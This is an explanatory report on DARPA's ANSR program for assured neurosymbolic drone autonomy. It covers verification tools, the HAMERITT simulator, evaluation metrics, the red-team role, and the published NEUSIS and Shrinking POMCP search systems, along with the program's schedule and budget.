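*BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Vanderbilt University that verifies such trees. The paper is one of the clearer examples of assurance work from ANSR because it acknowledges the DARPA contract that Ladner and colleagues attribute to the program.

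In their test, a drone flies to random goals on a 10-by-10 grid with 22 obstacles. A network with 1,000 neurons takes the positions of the drone and the goal and outputs a direction or no move. Those positions can combine in only 10,000 ways, so BehaVerify runs the network on all of them and stores the outputs in a table. A model checker, software that explores every possible sequence of states, then analyses the tree and the table together, and its result is exact for that network.

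Serbinowska and colleagues compared a network that was right on all its training data with one that was right on 99.95% of it. The tool proved that neither network ever flies the drone into an obstacle. It also proved that the first network always gets the drone to its goal, but it found a case in which the second stops the drone and never moves it again. The drone stays stuck because the network keeps getting the same input and giving the same answer. The slowest of these checks took 33 seconds.

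*Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018) describes a remedy for this kind of failure. A behavior tree lets the network fly the drone only while the drone is safe and a time limit has not expired. When either condition fails, a conventional controller takes over. The drone is therefore certain to reach its goal if the conventional controller is guaranteed to get it there.

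The table method doesn't extend to perception. A 100-by-100 grid would need 100 million rows, and a camera image has far too many possible values to list. BehaVerify can also write a network's layers as equations, but the drone test did not use that option, and the network in that test received the true positions.

Verification also found an error in explicit rules. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a published behavior tree for a drone, which its designer had already analyzed with formal methods. They added a requirement that the drone must land when its battery becomes critical, and BehaVerify found a violation. Some nodes in the tree resume the branch they were running before instead of restarting from the top. If the drone is already responding to a low battery, the tree can skip the check for a critical one, so the drone doesn't land. The earlier analysis missed this because its specification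 didn't cover the battery.

Design also affects how long verification takes. Proving that the same drone stays within its height limits took 87 seconds. After Serbinowska and colleagues rewrote the tree to keep its memory in explicit variables, the proof took half a second.

### Checking the next second in flight

Engineers can also postpone part of the analysis until the drone is in the air, when it has to consider only the current situation. Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation*, combine a conventional route planner with a learned controller that flies towards nearby targets. Every tenth of a second, the software does the following:

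1. It places five candidate targets along the line between two waypoints.
2. Starting with the candidate closest to the next waypoint, it calculates a series of boxes that estimate where the drone could be during the next second.
3. It selects the first candidate whose boxes touch no obstacle. If none qualifies, the drone needs outside help.

They ran 1,000 simulated flights on a small onboard computer, in a neighbourhood where the controller had not trained. Failures include collisions, running out of time and finding no safe target.

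| Method | Failures, fixed obstacles | Failures, moving obstacles | Average flight, fixed obstacles (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly straight to each waypoint | 33.8% | 57.0% | 13.5 |
| Earlier method with a learned safety check | 0.4% | 16.3% | 30.5 |
| Real-time reachability | 0% | 6.6% | 18.0 |

Choosing a target took about 10 milliseconds on average, and the software never missed its deadline. The improvement is large but doesn't prove the system is safe, because the software saves time by computing the network's command only at the centre of each box. If the network would steer left from the box's left side and right from its right side, the command at the centre might be to go straight on, and the next box could miss both real paths. The software is also given the obstacles' positions and movements, so the 6.6% doesn't include camera errors.

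This work comes from Vanderbilt, which has an ANSR assurance team, but the university reported it to the National Security Agency under a separate project, according to SoS-VO, a website for security research. Sandeep Neema, ANSR's first manager, has since taken over that project.

### Assurance cases as logic programs

Proofs, calibration flights and simulations still have to support one claim about the drone. An assurance case argues from this evidence to the claim, mostly in ordinary language, so reviewers have to look for gaps by hand. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to automate part of that review. The work comes from another DARPA program, Automated Rapid Certification of Software, though one author is at SRI, an ANSR assurance team.

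Whoever writes the case labels each statement with an object, a property and an environment. For the hospital example, these might be "drone", "position error under 2 metres" and "this district by day". Software translates the labelled case into a logic program for s(CASP), the reasoning system that chooses the drone's actions in Kimbrell and colleagues' work. The reviewer can then use s(CASP) to check whether the main claim follows from the evidence. If the position tests took place over an open field, their environment doesn't match the claim's, and s(CASP) can report which step fails and why. It can also search for "defeaters", doubts or counter-evidence that would undermine the argument.

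Murugesan and colleagues demonstrated the method on ArduCopter, an open-source drone, for surveillance missions. They also applied it to avionics and nuclear systems. An automatic check would be useful for ANSR because the case has to change whenever the mission does. An engineer who moved the keep-out zone to another district could see immediately which evidence no longer applied.

The check relies on correct labels, so the argument will still pass if someone mislabels the open-field tests as "this district". The logic program also can't check whether 99 calibration flights included enough smoke and glare unless someone has written a rule about it.

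### What AI-written proofs change

With AI systems that write machine-checked proofs, it takes less work to prove properties of the symbolic part of a hybrid system. An AI could write a new proof about the planner for every mission, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because the checker would reject any invalid step. This would do much to meet DARPA's requirement for specifications that change.

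The theorem would still begin with "if the position error is at most 2 metres". A checker can confirm that the drone's safety follows from this premise, but not that the premise is true on a smoky evening. An AI might find a proof that needs a weaker premise, such as a limit on the average error over a second. Perception would meet that premise more often, but someone would still have to measure how often.

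AI can also write the specifications, which carries more risk because a checker would accept a valid proof about a faulty rule, such as one that treats a no-fly zone as unsafe only when it is on fire. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend using large models as assistants and having other tools check their work independently wherever someone can define what counts as correct. They want engineers to check an AI-written specification for contradictions, trace it to the system's requirements and compare it with the system's observed behaviour.

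They propose a fuller contract for perception. A network that reports a pedestrian should also report its uncertainty, the time and place the report covers, and the conditions in which it is reliable. Outside those conditions it should report "unknown". The premise of the keep-out proof would then be that the position is within 2 metres or the network reports "unknown", in which case the drone stops.

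This is easier to satisfy. If the network flagged 29 of every 30 bad frames, the rate of unflagged errors would fall from 0.001 to about 0.000033, and the union bound for 300 frames would fall from 0.3 to 0.01. The engineers would have to show that the network flags errors this reliably, including errors from causes they hadn't thought of. They would also have to limit false alarms. If the network flagged one good frame in a hundred, the drone would stop about three times on every pass.

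## How does ANSR test its systems?

Proofs about the drone's planner depend on measurements of its perception, which engineers get by flying missions. ANSR's tests all build towards one mission, reconnaissance over a crowded city district. Once the operator has marked an area of interest, DARPA wants the drone to work out where it can fly, find the people and vehicles in the area, judge which are friendly, hostile or neutral, and map which corridors are safe and which are under threat. All of this goes into the common operating picture. The drone carries an effects payload to shorten the time between spotting a target and acting on it, but a human supervisor must approve any release.

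### From separate threads to live flights

For Phase 1, DARPA planned to test parts of the mission in separate "threads". Each thread assumes that the part under test already has what it would normally get from the other parts.

| Thread | What the software must do | What the test supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Choose safe routes | Perfect perception |
| Perception | Understand the scene and recognise activities | Safe flight guided by a human |
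| Picture-building | Build and analyse the COP | Both |

The teams train and test in a simulator called HAMERITT (Hybrid AI Mission Environment for Rapid Training and Testing), which STR and Microsoft built for the program. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes how it handles two of the threads. In the manoeuvre thread, the simulator reports a target's true location as soon as the target enters the frame of one of the drone's cameras. In the perception thread, an automatic planner flies the drone along a safe path that is guaranteed to bring every target into view.

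Both arrangements can flatter the software. A planner gets full credit for a car at the far edge of the frame, and a perception system never has to cope with a badly chosen route. Suppose a planner brings 90% of the targets into the frame, and a perception system identifies 80% of the targets on its guided flights. Multiplying the two predicts that the complete drone will find 72%. But if a third of the planner's views are so distant that perception succeeds only 40% of the time, the drone will find

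0.9 × (2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4) = 60%.

The complete drone can also do better than the product, because a good planner can have it circle a car for a second look when the identification is uncertain. Only a test of the whole loop can settle this. Phase 2 is planned to include that test, with perception, route planning and picture-building running together in simulation.

Phase 3 moves to live exercises at military sites, where soldiers' feedback and after-action reviews add to the scores. HAMERITT simulates a small drone such as ModalAI's Sentinel. Keno and colleagues planned to make its flight dynamics more realistic before the live tests, replace the suburban setting with a denser city, and add missions in which the drone follows, tracks or avoids something. Vanderbilt University is also building a small drone and a testing framework to find weaknesses before deployment, according to its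 *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*.

### What a HAMERITT scenario contains

HAMERITT generates two files for every scenario. One describes the mission, including the targets, the places to search and the places to avoid. The other sets up the simulated world, including the weather, the drone's sensors, and the starting point and path of everything that moves.

In an area search, the target is somewhere inside one or more areas of interest. In a route search, targets are on or near a route, which the file defines as a chain of line segments with a band on either side. HAMERITT also has short pursuit scenes. In one, two pedestrians chase a red car, and the drone must keep the car in view and find it again after losing sight of it.

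The mission file contains several kinds of symbolic information:

- An AOI is a soft constraint. The drone may leave it, but the target should be inside.
- A keep-out zone is a hard constraint, and any flight path that crosses one violates it. Zones can apply for a limited time. For example, the designers can close a street for exactly the period when a target drives along it, so the drone has to catch the car somewhere else.
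- Prior probabilities state how likely the target is to be in each part of an AOI.
- Scene descriptions relate the target to its surroundings. The entry "[Garage][RIGHT_OF][Car_123]", with the attributes "white" and "one door", distinguishes one car from identical ones nearby.

Other relations include "next to", "on top of" and "eventually", which marks a spatial relation that will become true later. The simulator's designers had to define each one precisely, and even simple definitions can go wrong. Keno and colleagues measure angles counterclockwise from the direction the car is facing, so 90 degrees is the car's left and 270 degrees is its right. Their definitions of left and right fit this convention, but they put "in front of" at 180 degrees, which is behind the car. This may be only a slip in the paper, but a team that wrote its software from this definition would look for the garage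 in the wrong place.

To test robustness, HAMERITT varies the snow, rain, dust, fog, wind, foliage, camera noise and time of day. Even light snow can hide a car's colour. For the program's first evaluation, HAMERITT produced more than 9,000 variations of area and route searches, all in one suburban neighbourhood. They therefore show much more about how systems handle changes in weather and traffic than about how they would handle a different district. Keno and colleagues also don't list jammed or false satellite signals among the perturbations, although a proof about a keep-out zone depends heavily on the drone knowing its own position.

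### One mission, step by step

Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *NEUSIS*, show a typical mission for Monash University's search drone. Four target cars are spread over three AOIs on a map 500 metres square, and the drone has five minutes to find them. A mission of this kind goes as follows:

1. The drone receives a description of each target, such as "red SUV", and the probability that the target is in each AOI.
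2. It decides which AOI to search first and how long to spend there.
3. It plans a route that avoids buildings, trees and keep-out zones.
4. It passes a red SUV outside the AOIs. This is a decoy with the right type and colour, and the drone should reject it because of its location.
5. Inside the AOI, it finds another red SUV and reports it. The report counts as correct if the position is within 5 metres of the true one.
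6. It moves on to the next AOI and continues until it has found all four cars or time runs out.

The drone has little time to search. If it flies at 5 metres per second and can identify cars up to 25 metres away on either side, it can sweep at most 1,500 × 50 = 75,000 square metres in five minutes, or 30% of the map, and only if it never turns back or slows down.

### Tenfold better than what?

DARPA's target was a tenfold improvement over current baselines. Its 2022 baseline was a remotely piloted drone with the best available machine learning. Given a moderate amount of training data, DARPA expected such a system to recognise objects with 60% accuracy. For activities, such as loading a truck, it expected accuracy of 30–40% or less.

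Accuracy of 60% can't rise tenfold, so the goal makes sense only as a tenfold cut in errors. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 4% would raise accuracy to 96% for recognising objects, and cutting it from 65% to 6.5% would raise accuracy to 93.5% for recognising activities. Other measures on DARPA's list, such as human effort and the time from detecting a target to acting on it, could themselves fall tenfold.

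The main mission scores concern the COP. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Shrinking POMCP*, a paper by researchers at Vanderbilt, SRI and the University of Szeged, define three of them:

- Completeness is the share of all the facts about the targets that the drone reported correctly.
- Accuracy is the share of the drone's reports that were correct.
- Latency is the average time between a change in a target and the drone's correct report of it.

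If the drone has to report the type, colour and location of four target cars, there are 12 facts to get right. If it gets only one car's colour wrong, it has 11 of the 12 facts, so completeness is 92%. Accuracy is 75% if the wrong colour makes the whole report on that car wrong. If the drone also reports six cars that aren't targets, which matters a great deal when it is armed, completeness stays at 92% but accuracy drops to 30%.

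The meaning of a tenfold gain also depends on the baseline. According to Cai and colleagues, the program's original baseline was YOLO-World, a network that detects objects from a text description, and Fields2Cover, a route planner for farm vehicles. Sweeping back and forth across a field is a reasonable starting point, but it is unlikely to be the best way to find four cars in five minutes.

### A loss of less than 5%

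DARPA's other numerical target is for robustness. A system should lose less than 5% of its performance when evaluators make semantic changes to the training scenarios, such as different types of vehicle or different movements. A drone that finds 90% of its targets in the original scenarios could drop to about 86% and still pass.

This is a demanding standard for a learned system, and it would expose a network that had memorised its training scenes. But a drone that finds only 20% of its targets in every condition shows no loss of performance, so the limit is useful only alongside a minimum score. An average can also hide a complete failure that an opponent could learn to exploit. If one variation in 25 combines fog with dusk, and the drone finds nothing in those conditions but performs as usual in the rest, the average loss is only 4%.

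Measuring such a small loss takes many flights. Suppose evaluators fly n missions in the original scenarios and n in the changed ones, and each mission counts as a success or a failure. If the true success rate is about 90% in both, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / n).

With 100 missions of each kind, the margin of error is 8 percentage points, too wide to show that the loss is below 5%. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,700 missions of each kind. One computer, running continuously, could simulate 1,700 five-minute missions in six days. Live exercises can't include nearly that many, so the robustness figure will come mainly from simulated flights.

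### Who gets the mission file?

HAMERITT's symbolic information makes it harder to compare hybrids with plain networks. Suppose the probabilities for a target's location are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in three areas of interest (AOIs), and the drone has time to search two. If it searches the two most likely AOIs, it reaches the right one 90% of the time. If it picks two at random, it does so 67% of the time, however good its camera and detector are.

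The effect was even larger in one of Cai and colleagues' tests, which gave the planner perfect perception of any target within 25 metres throughout. The drone found 21% of the targets when it visited the AOIs in random order, and 44% when it used a simple method to choose among them based on the map of prior probabilities. NEUSIS also starts with a true three-dimensional map of the buildings, trees and other fixed objects.

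A network that receives only camera images will lose to such a system, but the result would mostly measure the value of the mission file. Evaluators could give the network the same probabilities and map as extra inputs, or put them into words for a general model. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) does something similar, testing general models that handle both text and images by having them fly simulated drones according to written instructions. A human operator also flies every mission for reference.

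Hybrids may still have an advantage here. Soldiers usually know something about a district before a mission, and a symbolic planner can use a new zone or probability immediately, while a network might need retraining to use a new kind of input. To measure that advantage, evaluators would also have to test with mission files that are wrong, for example by hiding the car in an AOI to which the file assigns a probability of 0.1. If that probability were right, the car should be there in about one mission in ten, but an opponent who guesses the soldiers' expectations can put it there far more often.

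### Finding the car and obeying the rules

A drone can find all four cars and still fly over a hospital on the way. Keno and colleagues define any entry into a keep-out zone as a violation, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues measure violations. Their planners are designed to avoid the zones, but their scores don't measure how well that design works when the drone is off course. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* reports collisions separately from success, so readers can at least see reckless flying.

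Success rates can also hide false reports. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the baseline found 30% of the targets, but it sent so many reports that some were bound to be right. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are right with the share of targets found, was only 4 out of 100.

Counting violations and false reports would help, but the figures would still cover only the conditions the evaluators sampled. *ScenicProver* (2025) shows how such tests can fit into an assurance case. In its example, a simulated drone flies along a wall in wind and has to keep a set distance from the wall and the ground. Contracts for the sensors and controllers combine into a proof that the drone keeps that distance whenever the wind and other conditions are within their rated limits. The engineers then need simulated flights only for conditions outside those limits. The sensor contracts are assumptions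 used in place of figures a manufacturer might supply, so someone would still have to test the sensors.

### The red team

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is the program's red team. It is to build a test harness with adversarial AI, software that generates inputs designed to fool the drone's learned components across the full range of conditions expected on the mission. The laboratory also develops benchmarks for perception, planning and control, chooses the baselines and refines the metrics.

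The right attack depends on the claim being tested. If a team claims that its drone never enters a keep-out zone in winds below 8 metres per second, a single violation in lighter wind refutes the claim, however contrived the scenario. The red team should therefore search for the worst case. Random testing is a poor way to do this. If one scenario in 10,000 causes a violation, 9,000 random scenarios have a 41% chance of missing it. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, recommends automated searches for conditions in which a model leaves its safe range. It suggests that such a search could reveal failures under degraded satellite positioning far more cheaply than field trials. It also points out that testing a model only in normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is present.

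If the claim is instead that the drone fails on at most 1% of missions in its assured region, a contrived failure proves little, because the claim allows for some failures. The red team would need to test a random sample of missions from the region. At a 1% failure rate, the drone would fail about five times in 500 missions, and the chance of 20 or more failures would be less than one in a million. If the drone failed 20 times, the team that made the claim would have to withdraw it.

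This kind of test measures what DARPA calls "assurance validity", which doesn't depend on how capable the drone is. A drone that finds 95% of its targets could fail if its engineers had promised 99%. One that finds only half could pass if its engineers had predicted that accurately, and an operator could then plan around its known limits.

The laboratory is supposed to evaluate the other teams' technology and also to "demonstrate value" to military missions, as DARPA put it when it announced the teams. An evaluator who also has to show a program's worth has some reason to favour scenarios in which the drone does well. Publishing the failed attacks along with the successful ones would help outsiders judge how hard the red team tried.

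## What have the ANSR teams built, and how far has the program got?

ANSR has produced at least two complete search systems, both in 2024 and both only in simulation. Monash University built NEUSIS, and Vanderbilt University and SRI built a system around a planner called Shrinking POMCP. Each runs perception, a map of likely target locations and a planner in one loop, which DARPA had not planned to test until Phase 2. But the task is much simpler than DARPA's mission. The drone looks for cars by type and colour and doesn't have to work out what people are doing or who is hostile.

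### How NEUSIS looks for a car

The simulated drone has a camera, a depth sensor and satellite positioning. In the design that Cai and colleagues describe, a search for a red SUV works as follows:

1. A language model writes a short Python program for the description "red SUV", much as ViperGPT does. The program can call functions that find objects, outline them, classify them, track them and calculate their positions.
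2. One vision model draws a box around each car in the image, and another marks the pixels that belong to the car.
3. Classifiers estimate the car's type and colour.
4. The depth sensor gives the distance to each marked pixel. The software turns these distances into points in space and averages them to locate the car.
5. The world model checks the sighting, merges it with earlier sightings of the same car, and reports the car if it is confident enough of a match.
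6. The planner uses the updated map to decide where to fly next.

NEUSIS stores the Python programs and reuses them for similar requests, which saves computation. Reuse could also help with assurance. These missions involve only 16 descriptions of cars (two types in eight colours), so an engineer could read every program before the flight.

The world model applies plausibility rules to each sighting. For example, it discards any car that seems to be high above the ground or inside a wall, so it could miss cars in a rooftop car park.

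The world model merges sightings with Bayesian filtering, which gives more weight to precise measurements. Suppose the typical position error is 6 metres for distant sightings and 1 metre for close ones. A distant sighting places the car 12 metres from its true position, and a close one is exactly right. The plain average is off by 6 metres, so the report would fail the mission's 5-metre test. Weighting each sighting by one over its typical error squared gives weights of 1/36 and 1, which reduces the error to 12/37, or about 0.3 metres.

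Repeated views help with colour too. If red and orange start out equally likely and each view independently favours red by two to one, red is 67% likely after one view and 89% likely after three. With a reporting threshold of 85%, the drone would need all three views. Three frames from the same angle, with the same glare on the roof, would add much less.

The planner, SNaC, treats the choice of areas as a constraint optimisation problem. A general-purpose solver looks for the order of visits, and the time to spend on each, that give the best chance of finding targets. Suppose the drone has 300 seconds, needs 20 seconds to reach any area, and expects four targets in these places:

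| Area | Expected targets | Time for a full sweep (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 240 |
| B | 1.2 | 120 |
| C | 1.0 | 100 |

If the drone starts with A, the most promising area, it has 20 seconds left to search another area and can expect to find 2.0 targets. If it sweeps B and C first and spends its last 20 seconds in A, it can expect to find 2.35.

To reach an area, SNaC builds a graph of straight flight paths that avoid every obstacle and keep-out zone on its map, then uses A*, a standard algorithm, to find the shortest route through the graph. Inside the area, the drone keeps flying to the nearest grid point it hasn't visited. This is the easiest part of NEUSIS to verify because the graph, the zones and the algorithm are all explicit.

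### Where the improvement came from

The baseline combines the detector YOLO-World with the farm-field planner Fields2Cover, and Cai and colleagues replaced its parts one at a time. The F1 scores in the table are out of 100.

| Planner | Perception | World model | Targets found | F1 of final reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields2Cover | YOLO-World | No | 29.58% | 4.40 |
| SNaC | YOLO-World | No | 31.67% | 6.17 |
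| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | No | 36.17% | 24.44 |
| Fields2Cover | NEUSIS | Yes | 36.32% | 30.56 |
| SNaC | NEUSIS | No | 40.27% | 41.27 |
| SNaC | NEUSIS | Yes | 61.82% | 52.07 |

NEUSIS found about twice as many targets as the baseline. It missed 38% of targets, compared with 70% for the baseline, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. This is far short of the tenfold improvement DARPA wanted, although DARPA did not define its goal in terms of this score.

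The gain from each part depends on the order in which the parts are added. The new planner alone adds 2 percentage points, the new perception alone adds 7, and the two together add 11. The world model then adds another 22, but with the old planner it adds only 0.15. If the new planner is added last, it adds more than 25 points.

Cai and colleagues attribute the result to SNaC's routes, which show each car from more directions and so give the world model better evidence to combine. SNaC also uses the updated probabilities to choose its next area, while Fields2Cover sweeps back and forth regardless of what the drone has found. In both cases, the benefit comes from using the planner and world model together, which fits DARPA's expectation that the parts of a hybrid would help each other. This interaction also makes assurance harder, because an engineer who tested the world model with the old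 planner would have concluded that the model hardly affects how many targets the drone finds.

The simplest version of the world model provided most of its benefit. With this version, which applied the plausibility rules but did not merge sightings, the drone found 60% of the targets. Merging sightings by plain averaging lowered this to 58%, and Bayesian filtering raised it to 62%. The simplest version presumably kept the probability map and the reporting threshold, so the rules may not account for all of the benefit.

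A similar breakdown of the perception component shows that the largest gain had little to do with symbolic reasoning:

| Change, added to those above it | F1 of final reports |
|---|---|
| Older vision models, with distance measured at the centre of the box | 5.39 |
| Distance averaged over the car's pixels | 25.28 |
| Newer vision models | 30.73 |
| Colour and type classifiers trained for the task | 41.27 |
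| World model | 49.29 |
| Tracker | 52.07 |

If the centre of a box around a partly hidden car falls on a tree in front of it, the software places the car where the tree is. The baseline also measured distance at the centre of the box, because YOLO-World doesn't outline objects. The model that outlines cars for NEUSIS starts from a box, so Cai and colleagues could probably have added it to the baseline too, but they didn't test this. Some of NEUSIS's lead in F1 therefore likely comes from better distance measurement, which would help any design.

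The small differences in these tables may be noise, since Cai and colleagues give neither the number of missions nor a margin of error. If they flew 30 missions with four targets each, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two systems would be about 12 percentage points, and wider if targets in the same mission tend to be found or missed together. The overall gain of 32 points would exceed that margin, but the 2-point gain from Bayesian filtering would fall within it.

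In the test with perfect perception up to 25 metres, the complete SNaC planner found 55% of the targets, fewer than it found with NEUSIS's own imperfect perception. This is probably because NEUSIS's camera can recognise cars more than 25 metres away, so 55% is not an upper limit on what better perception could achieve.

The comparison includes no end-to-end networks, so it doesn't show whether hybrids beat them. The baseline is also a hybrid, in which a neural detector feeds a planner that follows explicit rules. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that NEUSIS depends on accurate positions and a ready-made map, and that they have tested it only in simulation. They measured its search performance but not its flight safety. Even as a search system, it would need close supervision, because about 40% of its final reports were wrong.

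### How Shrinking POMCP plans a search

The Vanderbilt and SRI system also has a perception component, a world model and a planner, plus a navigator that steers around obstacles. For perception, a detector first finds objects by general category, such as cars. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then checks the objects' attributes and their relations to other objects. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the planner.

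They model the search as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to describe decisions by an agent that can't see everything relevant. A POMDP has six parts:

- the possible states, here the positions of the drone and the targets;
- the actions, here a move north, south, east or west;
- the probability of each next state after an action;
- the reward for each action;
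- the possible observations;
- the probability of each observation in each state.

The drone doesn't know the state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each place where a target might be, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a target is equally likely to be in any of four cells, and the drone has an 80% chance of detecting a target in a cell it searches. If it searches one cell and sees nothing, the probability for that cell falls from 25% to about 6%, and the probability for each of the others rises to about 31%.

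Zhang and colleagues divide a map 400 metres square into 400 cells. With four targets and the drone, there are 400^5, or about 10 trillion, possible arrangements, even before counting the drone's altitude. No planner can consider them all in flight, so Shrinking POMCP samples them:

1. It draws a possible arrangement of targets at random from the belief.
2. It simulates a series of moves through a tree of possible futures.
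3. When it reaches a part of the tree it hasn't explored, it estimates the value of going there from the length of an A* path.
4. It uses the result to update the average value of every move along the way, and repeats the process up to 3,000 times.
5. It reads off the best move at each level of the tree until the path reaches a cell where a target is likely enough, or until it hits a depth limit. The drone flies this whole series before planning again.

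In each simulation, the planner chooses the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c√(ln N / n(a)),

where Q(a) is the move's average value so far, N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n(a) is the number that chose a, and c is √2. Suppose N is 200. A move north has an average value of 0.5 after 150 tries and scores 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77. A move east has an average of only 0.3, but after 10 tries it scores 0.3 + 1.03 = 1.33, so the planner tries east next. The second term keeps it from giving up on a move after a few unlucky samples.

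The drone gets a reward of 1 for finding a target. The first time it visits a cell, it also gets α times that cell's share of the total probability. If α is 1, a first visit to a cell with a tenth of the total probability is worth 0.1. If α is 10, that visit is worth as much as finding a target, so the drone explores more widely.

Ordinary POMCP, the method that Zhang and colleagues modified, makes one move and then plans again with new samples. If two likely areas are on opposite sides of the drone, the samples might favour the left one now and the right one a moment later, and the drone can waste time going back and forth. Committing to a series of moves prevents this, but it also means the drone doesn't reconsider its plan on the way.

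The drone starts at an altitude of 10 metres. If a cell has too few clear positions at that height, the drone climbs in steps of 3 metres, up to 30. If there are still too few, the planner treats the cell as a no-fly zone. This is a sensible precaution against collisions, but it means the drone doesn't search the most cluttered cells, which are good places to hide a car.

### What the Vanderbilt and SRI tests measured

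In a simplified two-dimensional simulator, Shrinking POMCP needed fewer decisions to find all the targets than ordinary POMCP, a back-and-forth sweep, or a greedy method that always moves to the most promising neighbouring cell. This means the drone has to stop and plan less often. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in search time, but the number of decisions doesn't show by itself whether the drone finds targets sooner. Ordinary POMCP needs 12 decisions to cross 12 cells. If Shrinking POMCP commits to four cells at a time, it needs three decisions for the same route, but the flight takes just as long.

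The planner is also sensitive to its settings. On maps with three likely areas, the average number of decisions ranged from 3.0 to 15.4, depending on α and how heavily the planner discounts later rewards. In their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues used the best settings for each type of map. An operator whose mission fits none of these types wouldn't know which settings to choose.

In HAMERITT's three-dimensional simulation, the researchers compared the whole system with a back-and-forth sweep that uses YOLO-World for perception. On average, 81% of the system's reports were correct, compared with 57% of the baseline's. The system also reported a larger share of the facts about the targets and reported changes sooner, which is better evidence about time than the count of decisions. But the system and the baseline used different planners and different perception components (the system's perception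 component came from SRI), so the comparison can't show how much the planner contributed. The share of correct reports probably depends mostly on perception.

These papers don't show which of the two systems is better. Cai and colleagues used a larger map and different scores, and their baseline performed much worse in its reports, which suggests that the tests themselves differed. The Applied Physics Laboratory, ANSR's evaluator, could settle this by running both systems on the same missions.

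### What the other teams have published

Much of ANSR's public output concerns components or methods that a drone might use later. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* reports $5.4 million in funding for the TrinityNS framework.

In 2025 several of NEUSIS's developers published NAVER, which locates objects in still images from a description. It uses explicit probabilistic logic to decide which object fits, and a finite state machine returns it to an earlier step when a check fails. NAVER develops the perception side of NEUSIS further, but it is not a drone search system.

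Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed Ctrl-G (2024), a method that forces a language model to obey a rule. It expresses the rule as a state machine. For each possible next word, it multiplies the model's probability for the word by the estimated chance that the finished text will satisfy the rule. Suppose the text must mention a hospital, and the model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the estimated chances of then satisfying the rule are 0.1 and 0.3, the products are 0.06 and 0.12, so Ctrl-G picks the second word two times out of three. A word that would make the rule impossible to satisfy gets a probability of zero, so the finished text always obeys the rule. A drone could use a similar method to guarantee that every mission plan includes a return point, but this would not guarantee that the plan is sensible.

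The University of California, Berkeley, developed Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, before ANSR began. An engineer can ask for "a car near the kerb, at a slight angle to the road" and get thousands of different examples. Keno and colleagues planned to use Scenic to automate HAMERITT's scenarios, which would make it easier to test systems on situations their developers have never seen.

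Researchers combine grants, so it is often hard to tell how much of a result ANSR paid for. For example, Brix and colleagues' 2023 report on verifying neural networks acknowledges funding from ANSR, DARPA's earlier Assured Autonomy program, eight National Science Foundation grants and several Air Force awards. The contributions of the two DARPA programs are especially hard to separate because both supported methods for verifying systems with learned components. A list of papers that acknowledge ANSR would therefore overstate what the program achieved alone.

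### The schedule

DARPA told bidders to budget for a start on 5 January 2023 and planned three phases totaling 48 months. It did not name the teams until 25 September 2023. Monash's award number includes the code for fiscal 2023, which ended on 30 September, so at least some awards were in place by then. The table shows when each phase would end if work began on the planned date or at the end of September.

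| Phase | Length | End, if work began on 5 January 2023 | End, if work began at the end of September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: separate parts of the mission, in simulation | 18 months | July 2024 | March 2025 |
| 2: the whole mission, in simulation | 15 months | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| 3: live exercise | 15 months | January 2027 | September 2027 |

In September 2024, Keno and colleagues wrote that the teams had used HAMERITT for an interim Phase 1 evaluation, and they described Phase 2 as future work. Phase 2 had been due to begin two months earlier, so work probably started some months after January 2023, or Phase 1 took longer than planned.

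If DARPA kept to its planned phase lengths, the program is now in Phase 3. The live exercise would come towards the end of that phase, so the lack of public results from it doesn't suggest that it failed. The simulated test of the whole mission should already have taken place.

Before the program began, DARPA expanded the assurance work from at most two planned awards to four teams. It had also allowed for two platform teams but chose only STR, so all four assurance teams depended on one simulator.

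### The money

Forecast International took these figures for ANSR from the Pentagon's budget documents of June 2025:

| Fiscal year | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 9.62 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 19 |
| 2026 (requested) | 4 |

The total is $46.6 million. Divided evenly among the program's ten organisations, the 2025 figure is $1.9 million each and the 2026 figure is $400,000 each. On either set of dates, most or all of fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) falls in the later part of the program, when engineers have to do the usually expensive work of integrating the system and preparing it for live flights.

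Accounting may be part of the explanation. According to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, the budget line that included "hybrid neuro-symbolic AI for trustworthy autonomy", almost certainly ANSR, went from $365 million in 2025 to nothing in the 2026 request because DARPA moved many projects to new lines. The new line for ANSR has nearly the same name as its old project. But moving a program between lines doesn't in itself reduce its funding, so DARPA probably did ask for less new money.

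The budget figures are consistent both with a program that was finishing on schedule and with one that DARPA had scaled back. Congress normally gives the Pentagon two years to commit research money, so some of the $19 million for 2025 could have paid for work in 2026. DARPA may also have kept fewer teams. It warned bidders that it might use their results to decide whether to continue funding them, and a live exercise needs only one working drone rather than eight competing sets of algorithms.

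### From the simulator to soldiers

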